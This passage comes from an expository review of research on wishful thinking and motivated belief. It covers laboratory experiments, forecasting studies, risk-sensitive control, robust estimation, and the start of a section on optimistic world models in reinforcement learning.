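*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. An electrode on one wrist could deliver a shock that they had earlier rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Before each trial they learned which tilt was dangerous. If that tilt appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds;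 otherwise they were safe. Their answers had no effect on the shocks. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so a habit of favouring one side couldn't affect the results.

People identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly, but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. Engelmann and colleagues use this gap as their measure of wishful thinking, because someone who leans towards believing that they are safe will identify safe patterns more accurately than dangerous ones.

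The first experiment also measured held beliefs fairly directly. After each answer, people stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, and the computer drew a random number in the same range. If the number was higher than their stated confidence, they won a prize with the probability drawn. Otherwise, they won it if their answer was correct. Under this rule, people have the best chance of winning when they state their true confidence. For example, if someone who is 70% sure claims to be 90% sure and the computer draws 80%, they have a 70% chance of winning instead of the 80% chance they would have had by being honest.

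The confidence ratings can be used to run the test from the first section, which checks whether beliefs average to the prior, as honest beliefs must. Half of the patterns were dangerous, but people's average belief that they had just seen a dangerous one was 48.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. Inattention or poor eyesight would have made people less certain without moving the average.

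The other experiments took place online and replaced shocks with losses of money.

| Experiment | People | Task | What people feared | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
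| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Failing to gain £0.50 | −5 |

In Experiment 2, when a correct answer could earn £8, people were right about 77.3% of the safe patterns and 60.3% of the dangerous ones. The log-odds of a correct answer were therefore 1.23 and 0.42. We would get these figures if the pattern on the screen contributed 0.82 and the wish to be safe added 0.40 for safe patterns and subtracted 0.40 for dangerous ones, so the wish had about half as much influence on the answer as the pattern did.

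Engelmann and colleagues considered two other explanations. One was that fear makes people careless. If so, people should have been more accurate overall when they faced no threat, but their accuracy without a threat was close to the average for safe and dangerous patterns under threat. The other was that people believed, despite the instructions, that answering "safe" would protect them. When asked afterwards, 81% correctly said that their answers had no influence on losses. The gap was 8.3 points for this group and 9.7 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

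The gap was also larger when the task was harder in each of the first four experiments. In the first, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others, and the smaller gap could not be distinguished from zero. An exponential tilt would produce this result without any change in motive, since it moves beliefs most when they are near 50%. The result also fits Kunda's claim, but the participants had little chance to build a case in the way Kunda describes, because the patch vanished almost at once and gave them nothing to argue about.

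People differed a good deal, and some leaned towards expecting the worst. These differences were fairly stable. In experiments 2 to 4, a person's bias in one half of the trials correlated with their bias in the other half at about 0.5.

### When paying for accuracy helps

In the economic models where people weigh comfort against mistakes, a larger reward for accuracy should reduce the bias. In experiment 2, Engelmann and colleagues raised the prize for a correct answer from £0.10 to £8. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but were no more accurate. The gap was 16.6 points with the small prize and 17.0 with the large one. Judging by the margin of error in the regression, the larger prize could not have reduced the gap by more than about 5 points. Raising the prize from £0.05 to £10 in experiment 3 made no difference either.

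The fourth experiment shows a different way pay can help. People had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of the dots were red or blue, so they had time to count them. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. The 53% who never counted took about three seconds and were right 73% of the time. Among people who sometimes counted, the larger prize did reduce wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that money reduced the bias when it led people to get better evidence, but didn't make them more honest about the evidence they already had.

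A larger loss should also have increased the bias, both in those models and in Mayraz's, where the shift in log-odds is proportional to the stakes. Yet when Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, the gap grew by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. This is weaker evidence against these models than it looks, because the loss grew fiftyfold while people's ratings of their anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 out of 5.

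To account for both results, Engelmann and colleagues propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to some limit, and not at all beyond it. Better evidence lowers the limit, but larger prizes and losses don't affect it. Burgh and Melo's model of censored beliefs, described in the previous section, has a similar structure.

Experiment 5 compared losses with gains. In each group, a certain tilt changed the payout: one group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever it appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained £0.50. Both groups could expect to have £8 after 32 trials, but only the people facing losses showed wishful thinking. Those hoping for gains were about 5 points less accurate on the patterns that would earn them money, which looks like pessimism.

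This reversal could be a form of insurance. Someone who reports seeing no gain may collect the accuracy bonus if they are right, which makes up for missing the gain. The effect was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, as we would expect if the others were insuring themselves. In that case, the reversal was in what people stated, not in what they believed. Engelmann and colleagues think losses have a stronger effect because they cause anxiety, which may explain why earlier experiments, nearly all about gains, gave such mixed results.

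### What people see and what they say

People might report seeing a safe pattern because it looked safe to them, or because they were more inclined to give that answer. Psychologists have long disputed which happens, as *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* explains. The review argues that motivation affects both perception and action, through separate systems in the brain.

One way to separate them is to fit a drift-diffusion model to people's answers and reaction times. In this model, a person adds up noisy evidence and answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds. A wish could move the starting point, so that the person needs less evidence to give the answer they want. Or it could change the drift, the average rate at which evidence accumulates, so that each moment of looking adds more toward that answer. The shifted starting point matters most for quick answers, because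 a person who takes longer has gathered more evidence to outweigh it, whereas a change in drift affects slow answers as well.

If the running total is the log-odds, these two effects match the two ways of applying the exponential tilt. A shifted starting point adds to the log-odds once, while a change in drift adds to them with every new piece of evidence.

*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* applied the method to people judging whether they were visiting a desirable or an undesirable factory. They could gather as much evidence as they liked, could not control which factory it was, and earned the most by judging accurately. *People's motivations bias how they gather information*, from Neuroscience News, reports that people stopped gathering evidence sooner when they reached the conclusion they wanted, and that they needed a smaller proportion of supporting evidence to reach it.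 A second sample showed the same pattern.

The best of the six models fitted to the data had both a shifted starting point and a change in drift. The starting point was 0.512 of the way between the thresholds, where 0.5 would be neutral, so the shift was tiny. If the thresholds corresponded to 90% certainty, it would be like starting with a probability of 51% instead of 50%.

Another experiment applied the same kind of model to 30 people in a brain scanner. They saw pictures that blended a face with a scene and earned 10 cents for correctly judging which was stronger. Before each picture, either a teammate or an opponent bet 40 cents on the answer. People shared their teammate's winnings and losses, but gained when the opponent lost. They leaned towards the answer their teammate had bet on and away from the one their opponent had bet on. Reading the word "face" in the bet can't explain this,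 because it would have pushed people towards "face" whoever made the bet. Again, a model with both kinds of bias fitted best. Brain activity specific to faces or scenes also increased when people wanted to see that category, which suggests that the wish changed how the brain processed the picture and not only which answer people gave.

These models provide limited evidence about belief. A shifted starting point, which researchers usually call a response bias, could also reflect a sincere prior belief that one answer was more likely. A change in drift more strongly suggests that the wish altered how people took in the evidence, but it could reflect either where they directed their attention or how they weighed what they saw.

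### Forecasting prices

Mayraz tested the model from the previous section on a more deliberate kind of judgement. In the experiment, published in 2011, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and forecast the price at a later date. Half were "farmers", who would sell wheat at that price, and half were "bakers", who would have to buy it. Everyone saw the same 12 charts, with prices between £4,000 and £16,000. At the end, the experimenter picked one chart at random and paid each student £1 for every £1,000 of profit, plus a bonus for accuracy. (Some groups received half as much for their profits.)

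The farmers' forecasts were £452 higher than the bakers' on average, with a standard error of £123. The true difference in belief may have been larger, because a farmer who dislikes risk has a reason to give a low forecast, which would earn the bonus if the price turned out low. Mayraz asked students afterwards whether they had shaded their forecasts and excluded the 13 who said they had. Including them lowers the difference to £390.

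Mayraz then tested whether the students were weighing comfort against accuracy by setting the maximum bonus at £1, £2 or £5 in different sessions. Under Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the bias in the £5 sessions should have been a fifth of that in the £1 sessions. Instead, the estimated difference between farmers and bakers rose from £298 to £569 to £645 as the bonus increased. The rise may be due to chance, but the data are inconsistent with the predicted fall. The bias was also larger for charts that left students less confident (£635, compared with £269 for the others), as both models predict. In the sessions with half the usual stakes, the bias was roughly half as large, but these sessions involved too few people to establish an effect.

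The estimated bias was £628 among the half of students who were more confident in their forecasts and £276 among the less confident half. If the bias had come from students who thought prices were unpredictable and just wrote down a number they liked, it should have been largest among those with little confidence.

Some psychologists argue that motivated reasoning depends on people's sense of who they are. For example, Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that a coffee drinker may resist the news that coffee is unhealthy because drinking it is part of their identity. But if the findings of Mayraz and of Engelmann and colleagues are right, a stake in the outcome alone can be enough, because neither the price of wheat nor the tilt of a striped patch affects a student's self-image.

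Mayraz's result has not replicated well. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online with 181 people and 20 charts, and added a group with no stake. They found the opposite effect, with bakers forecasting prices $427 higher than farmers did. Only the more risk-tolerant farmers made optimistic forecasts, as we would expect if cautious people were using their forecasts as insurance. But insurance makes sense only if people receive the profit on the wheat, and the only payments Huseynov and colleagues describe are an $8 fee and $10 for a forecast within $50 of the true price. If the profit was imaginary, the farmers had little reason to hope for a high price, and the experiment is a weak test of Mayraz's finding.

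Huseynov and colleagues also showed cattle producers videos of 18 bulls and asked them to predict the prices, as either buyers or sellers. The forecasts were optimistic, but the bias disappeared when the producers received breeding data on the bulls. Like the results with dots and patches, this suggests that people do little wishful thinking when they have good evidence.

### Guesses, probabilities and bets

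How people express a belief also affects whether a bias appears. A 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl combined many experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome. According to Engelmann and colleagues, the review found that desire affected people's predictions of what would happen, but found no such effect on their ratings of confidence or probability. In a 2022 draft of their paper, Engelmann and colleagues add that the evidence for desirability bias came from "marked-card" experiments, and that the review did not find the bias in related settings. In marked-card experiments, people judge the chance of drawing a card that affects how much money they get.

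Someone can make an optimistic prediction without holding an optimistic belief. Suppose half the cards in a deck are marked and drawing a marked card wins a prize. A person who knows this can predict "marked" every time without losing accuracy. They guess what they want, but they still think the chance is 50%, so the bias would disappear if they had to state a probability. Experiments that record only a choice between two answers can therefore exaggerate how much wishes affect beliefs. The confidence ratings in the first experiment by Engelmann and colleagues are especially useful because they showed a bias of about the same size as the answers did.

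Wanting an outcome can also change what people do without changing their estimates. Lahav and Santo (2022), in *Wishful betting*, gave people a stake in buying or selling wheat, much as Mayraz did. People bet more on the outcomes they wanted, but their beliefs showed no wishful thinking. Someone who saw only the bets might easily have concluded that the bettors were too optimistic.

Other experiments on gains have also found little evidence of wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues report that Alexander Coutts found it in only one of three tasks, and that Kai Barron found no difference in how people updated on good and bad news about winning money. Evidence from outside the laboratory can look stronger. When Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions, the fans were still too optimistic about their own teams. But fans know more about their own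 team and trust different sources, so their wishes may not be the only cause of their optimism.

### Good news and bad news

Most of the experiments so far gave people a stake and then measured a single judgement. In real life, people keep receiving new evidence, and a small bias at each step can build up. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) studied how people respond to such evidence. According to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*, 19 people aged 19 to 27 estimated their chances of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as diseases. They then learned how often each event happens to people in general and estimated their own risk again.

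Participants changed their estimates more when the news was better than they expected than when it was worse. This was true of 15 of the 19. Based on brain scans, Sharot and colleagues suggested that this happened because the participants' brains registered errors relatively weakly when those errors should have made them less optimistic.

Building on earlier work by Adam Harris and others, Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method itself can produce the asymmetry. In Engelmann and colleagues' summary of the objection, people who update correctly by Bayes' rule could produce the same results.

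Suppose a woman thinks that 30% of people get a certain disease, but that her healthy habits halve her odds. She puts her own risk at 18%. If she learns that the true rate is 10%, she should lower her own risk to 5%. If she learns that the true rate is 25%, she should lower it to 14%, because the disease is less common than she thought. But a researcher who compares the true rate with her estimate of her own risk will count 25% as bad news, since it is higher than 18%. The researcher's data will then show a large change after good news and a change in the wrong direction after bad news, even though she updated correctly both times.

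Someone with unhealthy habits would produce the opposite error, and across a whole sample the two errors could cancel out. They won't if most people think their own risk is below average, and most people can be right about that if a small minority runs a very high risk.

Jason Burton and colleagues tested the objection in 2022 by asking about events that people neither want nor fear, so that wishful thinking couldn't explain any asymmetry. They still found asymmetric updating. Their result shows that the method can produce the effect without any motive, but it doesn't show that motives contribute nothing when people do care about an event. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot had published a rebuttal of Shah and colleagues in 2017. Hutmacher and colleagues regard the dispute as unsettled.

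Even without the statistical problem, the original design could not show that wishes caused the asymmetry, because Sharot and colleagues didn't randomly vary what people wanted. Everyone wanted to avoid the diseases.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe a further objection, which Joseph Sommer and others raised in 2024, that people may be unable to bias updating itself. On this view, people can choose what to read and how hard to look for flaws in it, but once they have judged how strong the evidence is, their beliefs change accordingly. If that is right, what looks like biased updating comes from earlier bias in evaluating the evidence.

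Economists have tried to avoid the statistical problem by giving people signals of known accuracy and calculating the correct response. With the 80% signals from the first section, good news should add 1.39 to the log-odds and bad news subtract 1.39. If someone adds 1.39 after good news but subtracts only 0.7 after bad news, the researcher can see the asymmetry without guessing what the person believed about other people's risks.

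Most of these experiments give people news about their own ability or qualities. In 2011, David Eil and Justin Rao reported a "good news-bad news effect" in how people process information about themselves. Markus Möbius and colleagues also found that people gave too much weight to good news relative to bad. But Engelmann and colleagues describe the results of later studies as mixed. In one of these, Thomas Buser, Leonie Gerhards and Joël van der Weele gave people news about themselves in three tasks, and found no significant correlation between tasks in how unevenly people weighed good and bad news. The study had few observations per person, so it could have missed a stable trait. Still, the evidence for a general habit of favouring good news is much weaker than the early experiments suggested.

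### Remembering bad news

A person might correctly revise their beliefs after bad news but later forget the news. In a 2020 experiment, Florian Zimmermann gave people feedback about their performance on an intelligence test. Negative feedback lowered people's opinion of themselves at first, but the effect had largely faded a month later, while the effect of positive feedback lasted. Measuring beliefs only on the first day would not have revealed this bias.

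Zimmermann also found that paying people to remember the feedback accurately reduced the bias, which suggests that the information was still in their memory but they had not been retrieving it. By contrast, money alone didn't help in the experiments of Mayraz or of Engelmann and colleagues. Extra effort can sometimes recover a memory, but it doesn't let people look again at a patch that has left the screen.

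The wider evidence on memory is weaker. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Alice Eagly and colleagues, which found that people are slightly better at remembering information that suits their preferences. The results varied a lot between studies, and more recent work suggests that selective memory often plays little part.

Motivated people may have good reason to remember what they dislike. A voter who admires a politician might forget a scandal, or might remember it in detail to explain it away. Similarly, people on average prefer to read material that agrees with them, but some seek out the other side's arguments to rebut them. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that researchers can treat either pattern as a sign of motivated reasoning, which makes the averages hard to interpret.

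As in Bénabou and Tirole's model, selective memory biases beliefs on average only if people fail to allow for it. The people in Zimmermann's experiment evidently didn't correct for it enough, since those who had received bad news became more confident again without learning anything new.

### Priors that look like wishes

In everyday disputes, people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. When someone who supports a policy dismisses an unfavourable study, they may do so because they hope the policy works, because they already believe it does, or both. Political scientists call this ambiguity the observational equivalence problem.

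Differences in trust make the problem worse. Suppose a study of a policy is equally likely to be sound, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or worthless, in which case it is right half the time. A supporter thinks there is a 90% chance that the policy works. By Bayes' rule, the supporter should put the probability that the study is sound at 62% if it finds that the policy works, and at 26% if it finds that it doesn't. For an opponent who starts with a 10% chance that the policy works, the two figures are swapped. The two can therefore disagree about the quality of the same study even if neither cares whether the policy works.

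The two readers' beliefs about the policy are more informative than their opinions of the study. After an unfavourable result, the supporter's probability should fall from 90% to 79% and the opponent's from 10% to about 5%. Both readers should move in the direction of the evidence, even though they disagree about its quality. If the supporter became more confident instead, this simple account of trust would not explain it, but a more complicated one might, such as the supporter believing that the researchers always report the opposite of the truth.

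Caddick and Rottman, in *Motivated Reasoning in Causally Ambiguous Explore-Exploit Situations*, show how hard the two explanations can be to separate. In two studies, people tested economic policies to try to maximise an imaginary country's output. Afterwards, they wrongly believed that the policies they favoured politically had been more effective. The bias was larger when a policy's short-term and long-term effects differed, which made the evidence more ambiguous. Caddick and Rottman attribute the bias to motivated reasoning, and the effect of ambiguity fits that explanation. But people's political attitudes probably included sincere expectations about which policies work, and someone who expects a policy to succeed may reasonably treat an early failure as temporary.

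Researchers can rule out such explanations in several ways. In a 2024 experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. People then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing what it had found and others not. The judgments of those who didn't know showed what people think of the methods when the result can't influence them. Both prior beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias in people's judgments.

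A person's prior belief that a policy works may itself come from having long wanted it to work, so controlling for prior beliefs may remove part of the effect researchers are looking for. But someone may also support a policy because they think it works, and measuring belief and support separately doesn't show which came first.

Hutmacher and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about what an unbiased response would be. Some think people are right to be more critical of a study that contradicts what they have good reason to believe. Others think people should judge a study's methods the same way regardless of what it found. An experiment can show how people judge studies, but not how they should. The disagreement matters less when everyone starts with the same information and the experimenter can calculate the correct belief.

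Experiments that assign the motive at random give the clearest answer. Mayraz's farmers and bakers had no reason to differ in their prior beliefs about wheat, and Engelmann and colleagues could compare the same person's judgements when a left tilt was dangerous and when a right tilt was. The experiments by Babcock and colleagues and by Little and Nunnari, described in the first section, also assigned people a side at random. But this approach works only for motives that an experimenter can create, such as a payment of a few pounds or a role in a mock trial. Experimenters can't assign people a lifelong political loyalty or a fear of inherited disease, so research on those motives has to rely on measured priors and on what people choose to tell researchers about their hopes.

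## Estimates that depend on costs by design

A forecast sometimes ought to depend on what is at stake, although in Mayraz's wheat-price experiment a forecast that leaned towards the forecaster's interests counted as evidence of bias. Suppose a town asks an engineer for a single estimate of how high a river will rise, and will pile sandbags to that height. Each metre the estimate is too low costs the town nine times as much as each metre it is too high. The engineer's honest belief is a bell curve centred on 4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

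Raising the figure slightly wastes a little of the town's money if the river stays below it and saves nine times as much if the river goes above it. So the engineer should keep raising the figure until the river is nine times as likely to stay below it as to exceed it, which happens at the 90th percentile, 4.64 metres. The engineer's belief is still the same bell curve. If the town asks for the chance of a level above 4.64 metres, the engineer will say 10%, whereas someone whose beliefs centred on 4.64 would say 50%.

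*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives an example of how far apart such estimates can be. A forecaster's distribution for a volatile asset price has mean σ². The best forecast is σ² if the penalty is the squared error, 0.455σ² if it is the absolute error, and 2.366σ² if it is the error as a share of the forecast. All three forecasts come from the same belief, though the largest is about five times the smallest.

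Gneiting also simulated a statistician who knew how the price behaved and always forecast its true mean. The statistician did slightly worse on absolute error than a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day. An optimist who forecast 5 every day did better than both when error was measured as a share of the forecast. Gneiting therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance how their errors will be scored, or which feature of the distribution to report.

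When nobody has done this, past forecasts give only partial clues. In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) estimate which percentile a forecaster has in effect been reporting, assuming that the forecaster uses information well. They found signs that the US Federal Reserve's growth forecasts and a European weather model's forecasts of rain in London both exaggerate when extremes are expected. A weather model has no wishes about rain, so exaggeration alone is poor evidence that wishes have distorted a forecast. Schmidt and colleagues also argue that a forecaster's loss function can't be inferred from forecasts and outcomes, because the same forecast can be optimal under many different loss functions.

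It can be just as hard to tell the engineer from a real pessimist. If the harm rises steadily with the water, an exponential tilt towards bad outcomes shifts the whole bell curve upwards, so a pessimist could also arrive at 4.64 metres. Their estimates would differ only if the uncertainty changed. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the engineer would report 5.28 metres and the pessimist 6.56 metres, because the tilt's effect grows with the variance rather than the standard deviation.

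### Why costs enter a risk-sensitive filter

The engineer's costs affect only the figure that goes to the town. In risk-sensitive control, costs can also affect the quantity that a controller tracks from one moment to the next. An ordinary controller minimises the expected total cost. A risk-sensitive controller, of the kind that David Jacobson studied in 1973 and Peter Whittle later developed, minimises

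E[exp(γ × total cost)]

When γ is positive, the exponential gives large total costs disproportionate weight. For small γ, this is roughly the same as minimising the mean of the total cost plus γ/2 times its variance.

In the machine example from the first section, running a faulty machine for a period costs 10, and a repair costs 5. The machine has already run for one period, one period remains, and any damage will come to light only later. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the machine has been faulty all along is 0.2, and γ is 0.1. If the operator runs it again, the total cost will be 20 if it is faulty and 0 if it isn't. If the operator repairs it, the total will be 15 if it was faulty and 5 if it wasn't.

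Run: 0.2 × exp(2) + 0.8 × exp(0) = 2.28

Repair: 0.2 × exp(1.5) + 0.8 × exp(0.5) = 2.22

The operator should repair it. But an operator who used the probability of 0.2 and counted only future costs would get 1.34 for running and 1.65 for repairing, and would run it. An ordinary controller can safely forget past costs, because they add the same amount to every option. Here they don't drop out, because the exponential turns the sum into a product:

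exp(γ(past + future)) = exp(γ × past) × exp(γ × future)

A future loss matters more if the machine is faulty, because it adds to damage already done. The operator can allow for this by multiplying the weight on "faulty" by exp(0.1 × 10), which is 2.72, and renormalising, which raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.40. A calculation with this weight and future costs alone gives 1.70 for running and 1.65 for repairing, so the operator correctly chooses to repair.

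Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, derive the general rule. At each step, the controller does the usual Bayesian calculation but also multiplies the weight on each possible state by the exponential of γ times the cost in that state:

new weight on y′ ∝ Σ (old weight on y) × exp(γ × cost in y) × P(reading and y′ | y)

In the machine example, the log-odds of a fault go up by an extra 1 for every period of hidden damage. This has the same form as Caplin and Leahy's flow model, in which an agent tilts its reading of every new signal, except that here the tilt is towards the bad outcome.

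*Information States in Control Theory* (James, 2012) gives the equivalent equations for systems that change continuously. James uses the term "information state" for a summary of the readings that takes the controller's objective into account. An ordinary controller can use the posterior as its information state. In the risk-sensitive case, the running cost appears in the filter equation, and James concludes that estimation is no longer separate from control. He says the state of a quantum version of this controller depends on both knowledge and purpose.

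For the ship in the first section, the Kalman filter's estimate was 45 metres off course, with a variance of 3, whatever the penalty for straying. Suppose a risk-sensitive controller multiplies the weight on each position x by exp(0.005x²) to account for the penalty for being there. Its distribution then centres on 46.4 metres. If the owner makes the penalty ten times as large, the centre moves to 64.3 metres, even with no new instrument readings. If the coefficient on x² reaches 1/6, the expected exponential penalty is infinite and the method fails.

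Costs don't always enter the filter, even when the controller is risk-sensitive. Bäuerle and Rieder show that the ordinary posterior is enough if the cost doesn't depend on the hidden state, since the extra factor is then the same for every state and cancels out. Lleo and Runggaldier (2023), in *On the Separation of Estimation and Control in Risk-Sensitive Investment Problems*, prove that a broad class of investors can also estimate first and optimise afterwards without losing anything. This makes sense, because investors can see how much their portfolios have made so far.

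A failure of the separation principle doesn't always mean that costs have distorted the estimate. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the controller's actions affect what its instruments can detect. In one case, the action that the standard method recommends removes all information about the state from the measurement, and the controller would do better with a slightly different action that preserved some. Estimation and control can't be designed separately in these systems, but the Kalman filter still gives the true posterior, and the goal affects only what information the controller gathers.

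### Caution and optimism

The sign of γ determines which outcomes get extra weight. Suppose a cost is equally likely to be 0 or 10. With γ = 0.1, a controller treats this gamble as equivalent to a guaranteed cost of 6.2, so it is risk-averse. With γ = −0.1, the equivalent cost is 3.8, so the controller is risk-seeking.

The sign of γ has the same effect in the filter. A risk-averse operator gives the faulty machine a weight of 0.40, while an operator with γ = −0.1 gives it 0.08. Bayes' rule gives both operators a probability of 0.2, so anyone who read the weights as probabilities would mistake the first operator for a pessimist and the second for a wishful thinker.

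### Worst-case beliefs

Economists have arrived at the same tilt from a different problem, which is how to act on a model that may be wrong. In Hansen and Sargent (2005), *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, an agent has a model that fits past data well, but fears that the truth is slightly different in ways the data can't easily reveal. To find decisions that work reasonably well anyway, it imagines an opponent who replaces the model's probabilities μ with worse ones, p. If W(s) is the agent's payoff in state s, the opponent picks p to minimise

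Σ p(s) W(s) + η Σ p(s) log[p(s)/μ(s)]

The second term is η times the relative entropy, which stops the opponent from choosing something absurd. A large η means that the agent trusts its model. This is Caplin and Leahy's problem with −W in place of the payoff, so the solution is an exponential tilt towards bad outcomes:

p(s) ∝ μ(s) exp(−W(s)/η)

The paper's non-technical summary gives the example of the fear of deflation in 2003, when American interest rates and inflation were both very low. Following models that had worked well in normal times could have been disastrous if prices had started to fall. The summary suggests that the Federal Reserve helped to prevent deflation by giving particular attention to the worst case. With invented numbers, suppose a central bank's model gives deflation a probability of 10%, the harm from deflation would be 10, and η is 5. The bank then plans as if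 the probability were 45%.

In the 2005 paper, the agent updates its ordinary posterior by Bayes' rule and calculates a new worst case each time it has to decide, instead of updating the old one. Suppose the bank receives data that are four times as likely if no deflation is coming, and a new policy halves the harm that deflation would do. The ordinary probability falls from 10% to 2.7%, and the new worst case is 7%. If the bank had updated its old worst case of 45% instead, the result would be 17%, which would still partly reflect the harm that the policy removed.

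As Hansen and Sargent acknowledge, this has the odd consequence that the agent's successive worst-case beliefs about hidden states are inconsistent with those of one person learning over time. In Hansen and Sargent (2010), *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, the agent and the opponent fix their plans at the start, and a distorted filter generally replaces the posterior. In their example with linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs, the filter matches the posterior when the per-period payoff doesn't include the hidden state, a condition much like Bäuerle and Rieder's.

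### Is an honest posterior still available?

Whether the operator's 0.40 is a motivated belief depends on whether the operator treats it as the probability of a fault or as a weight for one particular decision. It may look like a motivated belief because costs account for its difference from 0.2 and the operator acts on it.

One way to find out is to check whether the agent still has an undistorted posterior for other purposes. The flood engineer has one, and so does the central bank, which can publish a forecast of 10% while planning for 45%. The risk-sensitive controller is less clear because it may store only the tilted weights. But its designer knows γ and the costs, so anyone with the readings can run an ordinary filter alongside it. The stored number becomes a false belief if another part of the system uses it as a probability, even though it was the right weight for the controller's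 own decision. For example, if the controller tells a repair crew that 40% of such machines are faulty, the crew will bring twice as many spare parts as it needs.

Mayraz's optimists and pessimists have only one estimate of how likely an event is. If they believe the chance is 40%, they will give that figure to anyone who asks and use it in every decision while their interests stay the same.

Another test is whether the agent would bet by the tilted figure. The flood engineer would refuse an even-money bet that the river will exceed 4.64 metres, but someone whose beliefs centred on that level would think the bet fair. This test works well if the person has no other stake in the outcome. Otherwise, the bet can serve as insurance. If the operator faces a hidden loss of 10 when the machine is faulty, a small payment is worth more to the operator in that case than when the machine is sound. With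 γ = 0.1, an operator who believes the chance of a fault is 20% would pay up to 40% of the face value of a small claim that pays out if the machine is faulty.

Fully insuring the operator against the loss would solve this problem, and the price would fall to 20%. But removing the stake could also eliminate a real motivated belief, as it would in Caplin and Leahy's cumulative model. A bet made after insurance therefore detects only distortions that persist without the stake, as in their flow model.

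A better approach is to leave the stake in place and reward accuracy with something unrelated to it, as Engelmann and colleagues did in their experiment with electric shocks. If people want the prize equally whether or not a shock is coming, they have no reason to use their answers as insurance. The later experiments used money for both the stake and the reward, so cautious people had a reason to say "dangerous", because the bonus for being right would offset the loss. People leaned towards "safe" instead. Their attitude to risk could explain this only if they liked risk.

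### What behaviour can't reveal

When a researcher sees only what people do, the explanations for it are much harder to tell apart. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that in the linear-quadratic case, an agent who doubts the model follows exactly the same decision rule as a risk-sensitive agent who trusts it completely, as long as η is the reciprocal of the size of the second agent's risk parameter. The first agent plans with distorted forecasts, while the second has accurate beliefs and is averse to risk.

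In the same paper, Hansen and Sargent also consider a consumer who decides how much to save when income is uncertain. The consumer's discount factor, the weight on satisfaction one period ahead relative to satisfaction now, is 0.9971. If this consumer fears that the income model is wrong, they make gloomier forecasts and save more. Hansen and Sargent calculate that a consumer with no such fear and a discount factor of 0.9995 would follow the same savings plan. So an observer can't tell from someone's saving, however long the record, whether they are worried about the future or just care about it more.

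Asset prices can help distinguish the fearful consumer from the patient one, because the two would value risky future payoffs differently. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* explains that economists can use the market price of risk to measure the fear. Prices are less useful for distinguishing fear of a faulty model from ordinary risk aversion. If a claim that pays out in a recession has a high price, buyers may be overestimating the chance of a recession, or they may know the chance and badly want money if one comes.

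Burgh and Melo proved that wishful thinking is equivalent to a taste for risk, so it raises the same problem with the sign reversed. In either case, researchers need data on beliefs as well as on choices. For a controller, an engineer can check the filter equation for the cost term. For people, researchers have to rely on stated beliefs, which may be skewed for separate reasons, as the engineer's figure of 4.64 metres was.

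## Reinforcement learning methods that make world models optimistic

An engineer can also read the equations a learning program uses to form its estimates, and in several methods those equations contain the reward. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics of its environment are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action.

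Some of these programs learn a world model, which is a model of the environment's dynamics. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The agent acts in its real environment, records what happens, and fits its model to the records. It then improves its policy using only imagined experience generated by the model, so any distortion in the model carries over into what the agent does.

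If an agent fits its world model only to recorded data, the reward affects which data it collects but not how it interprets them. An optimistic world model gives rewarding outcomes more probability than the data support. Some designers build such models on purpose, and others do so by accident.

### Conditioning on success

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a way to treat choosing actions as an inference problem. The designer supposes that the agent did well and works out which actions it probably took, instead of searching for the action that would bring the most reward.

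To make this precise, Levine gives every time step a label, "optimal" or "not optimal", and sets the probability of "optimal" to exp(reward). A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. The designer can arrange this by subtracting a constant from every reward, which doesn't change the results.

Let τ be a history, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and let p(τ) be its probability when the agent picks actions at random. By Bayes' rule, learning that every step was optimal multiplies p(τ) by the probability of all those labels:

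P(τ | optimal) ∝ p(τ) × exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) × … = p(τ) exp(total reward)

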